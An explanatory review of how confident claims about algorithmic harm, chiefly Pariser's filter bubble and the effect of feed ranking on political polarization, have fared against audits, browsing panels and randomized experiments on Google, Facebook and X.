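# How confident claims about algorithmic harm fared once empirical studies arrived

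## How a claim of algorithmic harm can be tested

Algorithmic harm is damage to people or society that results from the decisions software makes. Since about 2010, much of the public argument about it has been about the software that selects what people see on social media, video sites and search engines.

Three claims shaped the argument over algorithmic harm. The activist Eli Pariser argued that personalization encloses everyone in a "filter bubble", a "personal universe of information" unique to each user (interview in The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble*, 2011). The technology scholar Zeynep Tufekci argued in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers to ever more extreme videos. The psychologist Jean Twenge, in *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (2017), attributed much of a steep rise in teenage depression and suicide to phones.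 All three claims spread widely while the evidence was still thin. Researchers have since tested them many times, with mixed results, which raises the questions of how much of each claim the evidence supports and what people who now warn of risks from AI can learn from the outcome.

Each of the three is a harm claim, meaning a claim that a technology causes a particular harm to particular people at a particular scale. The original wording often left out some of these details. Pariser's interview contains no figure for how much narrower a bubble is than an ordinary media diet, and Tufekci's essay contains none for how many viewers had changed their views. Researchers have to choose the missing details before they can test such a claim, and two teams may choose differently.

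### What a feed algorithm does

A recommender is software that picks items for a user from a large collection. A feed algorithm is a recommender that selects and orders posts for each user of a social network. A chronological feed instead lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.

Nearly all social media recommendation algorithms are built around a forecast of engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Companies also care about things such as revenue and whether users come back next month, but nobody can measure those for one post at one moment, while engagement can be measured every time. The forecast is based mainly on how people with a similar record reacted to similar posts in the past.

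Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public document updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook ranks the posts in a user's feed. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model cuts them down to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will react to each post, using signals such as how often the user has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week. The system scores each post and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the feed.

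X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show where such a score comes from. For each post a model predicts the probability *p* of every kind of reaction. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the products:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from the 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose post A has a 2 percent chance of a reply, 1 percent of a repost and 4 percent of a like, while post B has chances of 0.5, 5 and 20 percent. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives A a score of 0.30 and B about 0.22, so A ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, A would score 0.13 and B about 0.18, so B would rank higher even though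 neither the posts nor the user had changed. Models predict the reactions, but people at the company set the weights and can change them, so a finding about a feed is tied to the time when the feed was studied.

YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012 and then by expected viewing time, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. YouTube now says that long-term viewer satisfaction is a goal and that survey answers are among the signals it uses.

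These forecasts are poor for any single person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts the software recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent. Narayanan argues that recommenders are powerful in the aggregate because they are good at identifying what will appeal to very large numbers of people and at matching niche material with the few who are receptive to it.

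### Four steps from selection to harm

A claim that a feed algorithm harms society involves four causal steps: the algorithm selects a certain kind of content, people see it, it changes them, and those changes add up to harm in society. Showing that one step happens does little to show that the next one does.

Suppose a critic claims that Clipper, an invented video app, is driving up eating disorders among teenage girls by recommending videos about extreme fasting. Researchers posing as fourteen-year-old girls open 100 accounts and play one dieting video to the end on each. An hour later, 30 percent of the videos Clipper recommends to these accounts are about fasting, compared with 2 percent for accounts that played a cookery video. The part of the claim about which videos Clipper selects therefore holds.

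Then 2,000 real teenage girls hand over their viewing records. Fasting videos make up 0.3 percent of what they watched, and 60 of the girls account for nearly all of that viewing. The rest never finished a dieting video, or scrolled past whatever came after it. The claim therefore fails for teenage girls in general, because a video cannot directly harm someone who does not see it. It could still be true of the 60 girls, but viewing records alone cannot show whether the videos made them ill or whether girls who were already ill went looking for the videos. Critics overstate their case if they rely only on the fictitious accounts, but the 0.3 percent average is also a poor defense for the company because it obscures the users most likely to be harmed.

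People making real arguments skip steps in the same way. Tufekci drew a conclusion about what happens to viewers, but her evidence was largely about selection. She watched campaign videos, opened a second account to watch others, and noted what YouTube offered next.

The last step is to estimate the effect on society from the effects on individuals, which requires accounting for how people influence one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Facebook in the United States in which some users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and a further 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed about four fifths of the total. Influence between people can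 also weaken an effect, so the change in society may be larger or smaller than the change measured in individuals.

What people watch today also feeds into the algorithm's predictions tomorrow. This matters for claims that blame the software. In a 2011 talk transcribed by Digitalcast, Pariser said that "you don't decide what gets in" to the bubble. Narayanan thinks "the algorithm did it" versus "users did it" is usually a false choice, because the two shape each other. He may well be right, but a claim that the algorithm makes things worse still needs a comparison with what the same people would have seen without it.

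### Which study can test which step

Audit studies test selection by recording what a system shows to real or simulated users. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, list five kinds, including scraping a site's output, running fake accounts known as sock puppets, and collecting what volunteers see on their own screens. Fake accounts allow clean comparisons because two of them can differ by a single click, but they do what they are programmed to do, which can include watching whatever comes next for hours, as few people would. Audits of output can also show that a system behaves in some way without showing why. Reading the code might explain why, but a review of 176 audits found only one that had done so, and that one did not concern a recommender. Bekavac and Mayer read X's published code and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that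 X has not released. Several of these gaps affect how X filters and ranks posts.

Researchers measure exposure with browsing panels, groups of people who let software log the pages and videos they open. A good panel shows how much of the suspect material people consume, how unevenly that consumption is spread among them, and whether they arrived from a recommendation, a search, a subscription or a link on another site. It does not show how the material affected them, and people who consent to logging may differ from people who refuse.

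Surveys can cover both use and state of mind, which makes them the cheapest way to look for an effect on the person, but they are weak evidence of cause and effect. If heavy users are unhappier, the app may have made them so, unhappy people may use it more, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both. Twenge conceded the second possibility in her article. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps establish which came first, though a third factor can still be behind both. Answers about screen time also depend on memory.

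Randomized experiments deal with this problem directly. Researchers randomly assign people to the usual feed or a chronological one, so the groups differ only by chance at the start, and any later difference beyond chance comes from the feed. This advantage shrinks if people drop out of one group faster than the other. The results also describe effects on individuals, not on society. People with a chronological feed still see posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on, so the experiment does not fully show what would happen without the algorithm. To measure effects on society, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole communities or clusters of friends, which is expensive and needs far more participants.

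In a natural experiment, researchers compare people whose exposure to a technology differed because of an event that nobody designed as a study, such as an outage, a school's phone ban or the arrival of Facebook at different colleges on different dates. Such studies can cover entire campuses or regions over several years, which few experiments do. The conclusions depend on the assumption that the timing of the event was unrelated to anything else that affected the outcome. If Facebook had come first to colleges where students' mental health was already getting worse, researchers comparing colleges by arrival date would mistake that decline for an effect of Facebook.

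The choice of study design can determine the result. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies of whether people on social media mostly encounter views they share. Studies of who connects with whom online often found that they do, while surveys and studies of the full range of media people use tended to find that they do not. Both findings can be true, since a person whose online contacts all share their views may still hear other views on the evening news.

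### How large an effect is

Studies measure well-being, hostility or knowledge on different scales, so researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on the outcome. In a hypothetical experiment, 340 girls use Clipper as usual and another 340 use a version without fasting videos. The girls rate their satisfaction with their bodies on a 100-point scale, where scores typically have an SD of 20 points. After a month, the second group averages 2 points higher, an effect of 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a girl from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

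The 0.1 is an estimate, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly −0.05 to 0.25 SD. Researchers calculate this range so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers would report a null result, meaning that they detected no effect. But the interval also includes an effect two and a half times as large as their estimate, so a null result here would not show that there is no effect.

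Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a true effect of 0.1 SD, the Clipper experiment has power of about 26 percent, so it would miss the effect about three times out of four. Reaching the usual target of 80 percent would take about 1,570 girls in each group.

Survey researchers often report the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in one measure goes along with variation in another. It is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 explains 1 percent of the variance. But the same correlation implies a gap of 0.4 standard deviations (SD) in the outcome between a very heavy user, two SD above average use, and a very light one, two SD below. The measure can also miss harm. If every teenager used an app for exactly three hours a day, use would explain none of the differences between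 them, even if it had harmed them all.

A small average effect can still mean many victims. Suppose 5 percent of girls score beyond the threshold for diagnosing an illness, and everyone's score then worsens by 0.1 standard deviations (SD). The share beyond the threshold rises to about 6.1 percent, or 11,000 more girls in every million. Newspapers could report this same result as a 22 percent rise in risk or as a trivial tenth of an SD.

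### What can become of a claim

Five words describe how a harm claim can stand after testing, and the sections that follow use them strictly.

| Word | When it applies | Example from the invented app |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A step the claim needs fails, in studies able to detect an effect of the stated size | Large, representative viewing records show almost no girl ever sees a fasting video |
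| Reduced in size | The effect exists but is smaller than stated | The critic said 0.5 SD; large experiments find 0.1 |
| Narrowed | The claim holds only for some people, platforms or periods | Harm appears among the heaviest viewers and not among other girls |
| Untested | No study has examined a necessary step with a suitable design and enough power | Nobody has compared girls who see the videos with similar girls who do not |
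| Confirmed | Every step the claim needs has held, for the people and at the size stated | Audits, viewing records, experiments and clinic data all support it |

A claim can get different labels at different steps. The claim about Clipper, for example, held at selection but failed at exposure for most girls. Two labels can also apply at once, if an effect is both smaller than claimed and limited to one group. A null result from an experiment as small as the one above does not refute a claim, because an experiment of that size cannot reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

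Claims of algorithmic harm can stay untested for years. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, called this a "failing cycle". A company may change a feed's ranking weights before a careful study of the feed appears.

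## Whether algorithms trap people in filter bubbles

The filter bubble is the oldest of the three claims, and it started with a very small experiment. Pariser told The Marginalian that after reading a Google blog post about personalized search, he and a friend tried a search and got results that were "almost entirely different". A reviewer of his book, quoted in The Week, asked a handful of Google users across the country to search for the same phrase from the news, and their results were almost identical. Neither test involved enough people to show what is normal, but larger studies have since measured how much search results differ between users.

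### What Pariser claimed

*Cause for Concern*, an extract from Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes software that watches what people do online, predicts what they will want next and uses those predictions to filter what each of them sees. Pariser accepted that people had always favored media that suited their interests, but he thought the filter bubble was new in three ways. First, each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. Second, the bubble is invisible, because Google does not explain why it shows a user one result and not another. A friend of his who got investment information about the oil company BP had no idea why, since she was not a stockbroker. Third, nobody chooses to enter the bubble, whereas people choose to turn on Fox News.

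The filter bubble claim is true only if personalization gives different people substantially different material. The software, rather than people's own choices, must also leave them with a narrower range than they would have had without personalization. Pariser offered little evidence on any of this. He reported an engineer's remark that Google tracked 57 signals about each user, but the number of signals used in ranking doesn't measure how much the results differ.

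The condition about choice separates Pariser's worry from an older one. In *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people would use the internet to assemble a "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only what they already liked. He described a Colorado experiment in which about 60 people, in all-liberal or all-conservative groups of five or six, discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes. In almost every case people held more extreme views afterwards, and they disagreed less with the rest of their group.

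Sunstein calls such settings echo chambers and mainly blames the people in them. "Freedom of choice can produce self-sorting", he said in a 2017 interview that Harvard Law School republished. He also anticipated the role of software, mentioning in the 2007 essay websites that work out what "people like you" enjoy and build the Daily Me for the user. Echo chambers can form without such software, which filter bubbles require by definition.

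Selective exposure is the habit of choosing sources one agrees with. A conservative who watches Fox News every evening and also reads a middle-of-the-road local paper practices selective exposure but does not live in an echo chamber. Selective exposure, echo chambers and filter bubbles can all produce similar browsing histories, so a test of Pariser's claim has to record what the software offered separately from what people chose.

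### Search results are much alike

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) examined Google, the company Pariser started with, and separated what the search engine showed people from what they chose to visit. The researchers recruited Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections and asked them to install a browser extension that saved every page of Google results as it appeared on the screen. It captured about 105,000 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also logged which results people clicked and which sites they visited overall.

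They gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats had shared its links on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans had. Then they compared the average score for strong Republicans with the average for strong Democrats.

| What the researchers measured | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results people saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
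| All news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results is about as large as the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap in all news visited that year is about as large as the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Google showed the two camps nearly the same mix of outlets, and their own clicks widened the gap. Even the small differences in results largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's age, other characteristics and search terms, which people also choose.

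The extension's users were volunteers, and a partisanship score would miss other differences. If Google showed one person BP's share price and another its safety record, the two sets of results could still have identical scores. The findings are therefore strong evidence against a political filter bubble on Google, but much weaker evidence against the broader idea that everyone sees different information about the world.

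*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) examined how politically mixed the audiences of news sites were. Participants placed themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated the variance in these scores among each site's visitors. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through it, so search brought news sites a more politically mixed readership. Google's ranking may not be the cause, because people may search for different kinds of news than they read on a favorite home page.

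### What Facebook's ranking took out

Facebook has more room to personalize than a search engine, because users do not type in what they want. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) used the company's records on 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics in their profiles. For each user, they compared the news that friends had shared, the part that appeared in the feed, and the part the user clicked. They counted a story as cross-cutting if most of the people who shared it were from the other political side.

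If Facebook users had received serious news from random people on the site, about 45 percent of what liberals saw and 40 percent of what conservatives saw would have been cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the other political side. Among the stories their friends actually shared, the figures were 24 and 35 percent. Ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8 percent less likely than a congenial one to reach a liberal's screen and 5 percent less likely to reach a conservative's. By these figures, ranking would have reduced the cross-cutting share of a liberal's feed from 24 percent to about 22.5 percent.

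Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure to cross-cutting stories more than the algorithm did. That is true of conservatives, who were 17 percent less likely to click a cross-cutting story than a congenial one. For liberals the figure was 6 percent, slightly less than the effect of ranking. Liberals' friendships had a much larger effect, reducing the share of cross-cutting stories from 45 to 24 percent.

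All three authors worked for Facebook, and people who state their politics in their profiles may not behave like those who don't. The study also treated the friend network as given, although Facebook suggests friends. Messing has since acknowledged that criticism. The small ranking effect is therefore an estimate for one piece of Facebook's software during six months of 2014 and early 2015.

### More divided and more mixed at once

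People also get news outside Facebook and Google. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) studied the browsing records of 50,000 regular news readers, selected from 1.2 million Americans who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their data. They scored each outlet by the share of its readers who had voted Republican, and measured segregation as the expected difference in score between the outlets that two randomly chosen people visit.

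Ideological segregation was higher for articles people reached through social media than for articles they reached by going directly to a news site. The difference was slight for reporting and larger for opinion pieces. But people who came through social media and search also saw more from the side they liked less.

These seemingly contradictory results can both be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one person reads only CNN, which scores 0.42 on the researchers' scale, and another reads only NBC News, which scores 0.50. They are 0.08 apart, and neither sees an outlet from the other side. Then both start finding articles on social media. The first reads nine articles from the Huffington Post (0.35) for every one from Fox News (0.59), and the second does the reverse. Their averages are now 0.19 apart, more than twice as far as before, but each person also sees some news from the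 other side.

Whether social media made news reading worse therefore depends on whether one minds the distance between people or the lack of variety within each person's reading. Pariser worried about both. Either effect was limited in the spring of 2013, when Flaxman and colleagues collected their data, because 75 percent of the traffic was ordinary reporting that people reached directly, and only about 1 in 300 clicks leading out of Facebook went to substantive news. Social media and search played a larger role in opinion reading, accounting for about a third of it. The records covered only desktop computers, and they cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from that of a friend who posts a link.

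### Why segregation on Facebook does not prove a bubble

The largest study of exposure seems at first to support Pariser. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, analyzed aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Their segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see all the same sources and 1 if they share none. Segregation was high. It was higher for the news that appeared in people's feeds than for the news that could have appeared, and higher still for the news people engaged with. It was also lopsided, in that a substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost wholly conservative audience, and that part contained much of the misinformation.

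A filter bubble would make ideological segregation rise after ranking. But Solomon Messing pointed out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the researchers find this rise only when they count by website. When they count individual stories, segregation is on average the same before and after ranking.

Messing suggests, though without claiming to have proved it, that the reason may be sites that host both left-wing and right-wing content. Liberals share left-wing YouTube videos and conservatives share right-wing ones, but a count by website records only that both groups saw youtube.com, which makes YouTube look like common ground. If Facebook's ranking then favors its own videos over links to YouTube, this apparent common ground shrinks and measured segregation rises, even though nobody's feed has become more one-sided.

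Messing has an interest in the matter because he used to work at Facebook and co-authored the 2015 study. But his argument rests on the other team's own figures, and that team also warned that counting by website understates segregation. Counting stories is the better method, and it gives two results that people tend to conflate: Americans on Facebook saw very different political news, and ranking added nothing to the difference on average. Ranking slightly increased the difference for stories posted by users and pages, and decreased it for those posted in groups.

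Facebook's software may still have contributed to the segregation. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that pages and groups drove it more than posts between users did, and Facebook recommends both pages and groups. Someone who joined a partisan group because Facebook suggested it would have a one-sided set of posts before the algorithm ranked them. The study started from the set of posts available to each user, so it could not measure how much Facebook's past recommendations had shaped that set.

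Comparing Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one comes closer to the question Pariser raised. In a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, the usual feed contained more from both like-minded and opposing sources, and less from moderate or mixed ones. Messing notes that for political posts alone, the usual feed contained less from like-minded sources than the chronological one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing less like-minded material had no measurable effect on people's attitudes.

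### How many people hear only one side

The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review with data up to 2021, gives most weight to studies of everything people read and watch, because records from one platform cannot show that someone is cut off from other views. In a 2020 survey of seven countries, about 2 percent of people in Britain used only left-leaning news sources and about 5 percent used only right-leaning ones. Around 5 percent used sources from only one side in most of the other countries, but more than 10 percent did in the United States. Tracking of British web use during the 2019 election gave similar numbers. In every country surveyed, people who regularly read no online news far outnumbered those in echo chambers.

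The review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Studies in several countries had found that people who use search engines and social media get slightly more varied news than people who do not. This is plausible because the median person in Britain uses just one online news source a week, so an unfamiliar newspaper in search results or an article posted by a cousin can add variety.

Most of these studies compare people who use a platform with people who do not, or visits through the platform with direct visits. But Pariser's claim is about personalization, and an unpersonalized Facebook might widen people's reading even more than the real one does. The Reuters Institute review offers strong evidence that platforms do not leave most people with less varied news than they would otherwise get. Its evidence on the effects of personalization within a platform is weaker, and the studies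 of Google and Facebook are more informative on that question.

### Why reviews of the same subject disagree

Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. The 76 mostly found that like-minded users cluster together online, which does not account for what else those users read and watch. Only seven of the 129 studies compared platforms using data on users' behavior. The review also treats echo chambers and filter bubbles as the same thing, so its tally cannot show how often algorithms were responsible.

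The confusion persists even among researchers who use only Pariser's term. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues examined 40 studies of filter bubbles and found that they measured three different things. Some studies measured what a recommender offers, for instance by comparing the range of topics and politics in recommendations on two news websites. Others measured what users click or watch. The rest tested whether people's preferences harden over repeated rounds of recommendation and response. A recommender can offer varied content to someone who always clicks on the same thing, so one team can correctly report a bubble where another correctly reports none. Pariser is partly responsible for the confusion, since his book uses the term for the loss of chance discoveries, for "invisible autopropaganda" and for a diet of sex and gossip.

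Some recent studies still report filter bubbles. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025. Participants rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". The largest of the three profiles the researchers identified consisted of younger people who knew a good deal about how Facebook picks posts but still said they favored agreeable ones. Pariser thought the invisibility of the bubble was part of the danger, but these answers suggest that knowing about the algorithm may not be enough to change people's habits.

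The paper further suggests that algorithms may be amplifying partisan exposure while giving an illusion of diversity, but its design cannot support that. The researchers asked people what they believed about their feeds but did not record what the feeds contained. They questioned each person only once, which leaves cause and effect open, and they recruited through social media and personal contacts. Fewer than 7 percent of the 6,625 people who opened the survey finished it. A study that combined the same questions with saved copies of people's feeds could test the suggestion.

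### Which versions survive

Studies of the United States in 2018 and 2020 refute the claim that Google gives people of different politics separate universes of news. For Facebook, the evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim. Its ranking removed a little cross-cutting news in 2014, and in 2020 it made no difference to segregation on average when researchers counted stories. A few percent of people in most of the European countries studied, and more than a tenth of Americans, do have one-sided news diets. These diets are most common among committed partisans, and the evidence suggests they result mainly from people's own choices, which makes them echo chambers in Sunstein's sense. None of these studies tested how far recommendations of friends, pages and groups push people into echo chambers.

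Most of this evidence is American, and the usual measures are designed for two political sides. A scale from Democrat to Republican has no obvious counterpart in a parliament with six parties, where a Green voter who reads only social democratic newspapers might count as sheltered or as open-minded. Results from one country may not apply even to another in the same region. One study in the review by Hartmann and colleagues found that follower networks formed separate political camps on Hungarian Twitter but not on Polish Twitter.

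Private messaging is another gap in the evidence, because researchers can rarely see what circulates in a closed WhatsApp group. A one-sided group would be an echo chamber rather than a filter bubble, however, since its members choose what to post and no feed algorithm ranks the messages.

Pariser's original claim has the best chance of proving right on short-video apps. On Facebook in 2014, what people saw depended far more on their friends than on ranking. TikTok fills its main feed largely with videos from strangers, so its software can narrow what a user sees much more. Hartmann and colleagues found only a few studies of such apps, partly because the companies limit access to data and video is hard to analyze. One, on TikTok and the Chinese apps Douyin and Bilibili, concluded that feed algorithms help echo chambers form, to a degree that varies between cultures.

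## Whether feed ranking changes political attitudes

A one-sided feed does political damage only if it changes the people who read it. Critics of feed algorithms claim that ranking posts by expected engagement makes people more polarized, because angry partisan posts attract clicks and replies. They also claim that ranking pushes people's views in a particular direction.

Researchers have run large randomized experiments on both claims, and the results depend on which attitude they measured. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Surveys measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so a Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55. Party identity is the party people say they belong to. Opinions on current issues cover questions such as whether immigration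 matters more than health care, or whether Ukraine deserves support.

People often use "polarization" for changes in political views, party affiliation and hostility toward the other party, but these can change separately. If a feed leads both Democrats and Republicans to see crime as the most urgent problem, both groups have moved to the right, yet nobody has changed party and the two sides may dislike each other no more than before. Someone can also come to loathe the other party without changing their mind about any policy.

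### The Meta experiments of 2020

Meta and outside academics jointly ran the largest experiments during the 2020 American election. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the researchers recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 194,000 Facebook users agreed to take part, 1.3 percent of those who saw the invitation. The feed experiments ran from late September to late December, with surveys before and after the vote.

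*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization and disagreement over issues, but it had no detectable effect on either, or on knowledge of the news or whether people said they had voted.

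A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Within the sample, they also knew less about current events. Their polarization stayed about the same.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea more directly. Among 23,377 Facebook users, they compared the usual feed with one that ranked lower all content from friends, groups and pages on the user's own political side. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what people saw. Sources from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because much of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning. People also engaged more readily with the like-minded posts they still saw.

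Nyhan and colleagues then compared eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight. The study had enough participants to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 SD.

One likely reason attitudes did not change is that politics makes up little of Facebook. For the median user, civic posts were 6.9 percent of the feed and news 6.7 percent. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues also reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that more of it might polarize people even if less of it does not make them less polarized. They also could not measure how years of using Facebook had already affected the participants.

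In a release from his university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess said that ranking and resharing substantially shape people's experience of the platforms, but that the team found limited evidence of any effect on attitudes or on behavior elsewhere.

### The dispute over the comparison feed

Meta's role in the project drew criticism from the start. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous and transparent but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

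A more specific objection concerns the usual feed, the comparison in all three experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that around the election Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to Facebook's feed algorithm. The changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24 percent from election day, 3 November, until early March. More than half of the three-month experiment fell within that period.

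The criticism matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some readers concluded from this that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Temporary measures may have caused part of the gap, but a rough calculation suggests that they do not explain all of it. If the measures had cut untrustworthy content by 24 percent for the whole experiment, the algorithmic feed without them would still have had about 22 percent less than the chronological feed. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of false stories around the election could have distorted the 24 percent figure.

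Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a comparison with some other ranking system might have given different results. That caveat only partly answers Bagchi and colleagues, who object that the usual feed itself changed partway through the study. The null results on attitudes still stand, but they apply to a Facebook that was suppressing misinformation unusually hard. Nyhan and colleagues took their final measurements of attitudes in November and December, while that suppression was in force. It remains unknown how participants' attitudes would have compared after three months of an ordinary Facebook feed.

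### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can study a feed without the company's help by altering it on the user's own computer. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a custom browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed and reordered it before it appeared on the screen. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

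The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of 2024. After three days with an unaltered feed, some spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while others saw extra hostile posts from their own side for a week. Each group had a control group whose feed stayed the same. On the feeling thermometer, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls did (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals narrowly exclude zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

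The extension pushed down about 85 hostile posts per person per day to produce the warmer ratings, while about 11 extra posts a day produced the colder ones. This difference hints at the asymmetry that worried Nyhan and colleagues, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out.

The amount of hostile material in their feeds probably explains much of why these users changed when Facebook's did not. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and hostile posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw at the start. Removing nine tenths of those posts took out almost a tenth of the feed. On Facebook, uncivil posts made up about 3 percent of the feed, so the chronological feed, which halved them, removed only about 1.5 percent and also added untrustworthy content. The definitions of "hostile" and "uncivil" differ, but the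 gap is large.

Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts can change feelings, but engagement ranking would have this effect only if it favored such posts. The Facebook results suggest that it did in 2020, since the usual feed had nearly twice as much uncivil content as the chronological one. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement there might therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

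The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues lasted only ten days, and the final survey came the day after it ended. Participants reported more anger and sadness while scrolling past the extra posts, but the researchers no longer detected an effect on emotions in the final survey.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. They held a competition for better ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied one of the five, or none, to the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. One algorithm promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another did the same and demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts that defied political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties.

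Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between the two thermometer ratings shrank by about 1.5 points, because people felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. All five estimates were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own, the one for adding news and the one for promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X.

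The result is fragile for so large an experiment. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which makes serious bias less likely. Affective polarization was also one of ten preregistered main outcomes, and testing ten outcomes raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction using different methods, which is a better reason to believe the finding than its significance level.

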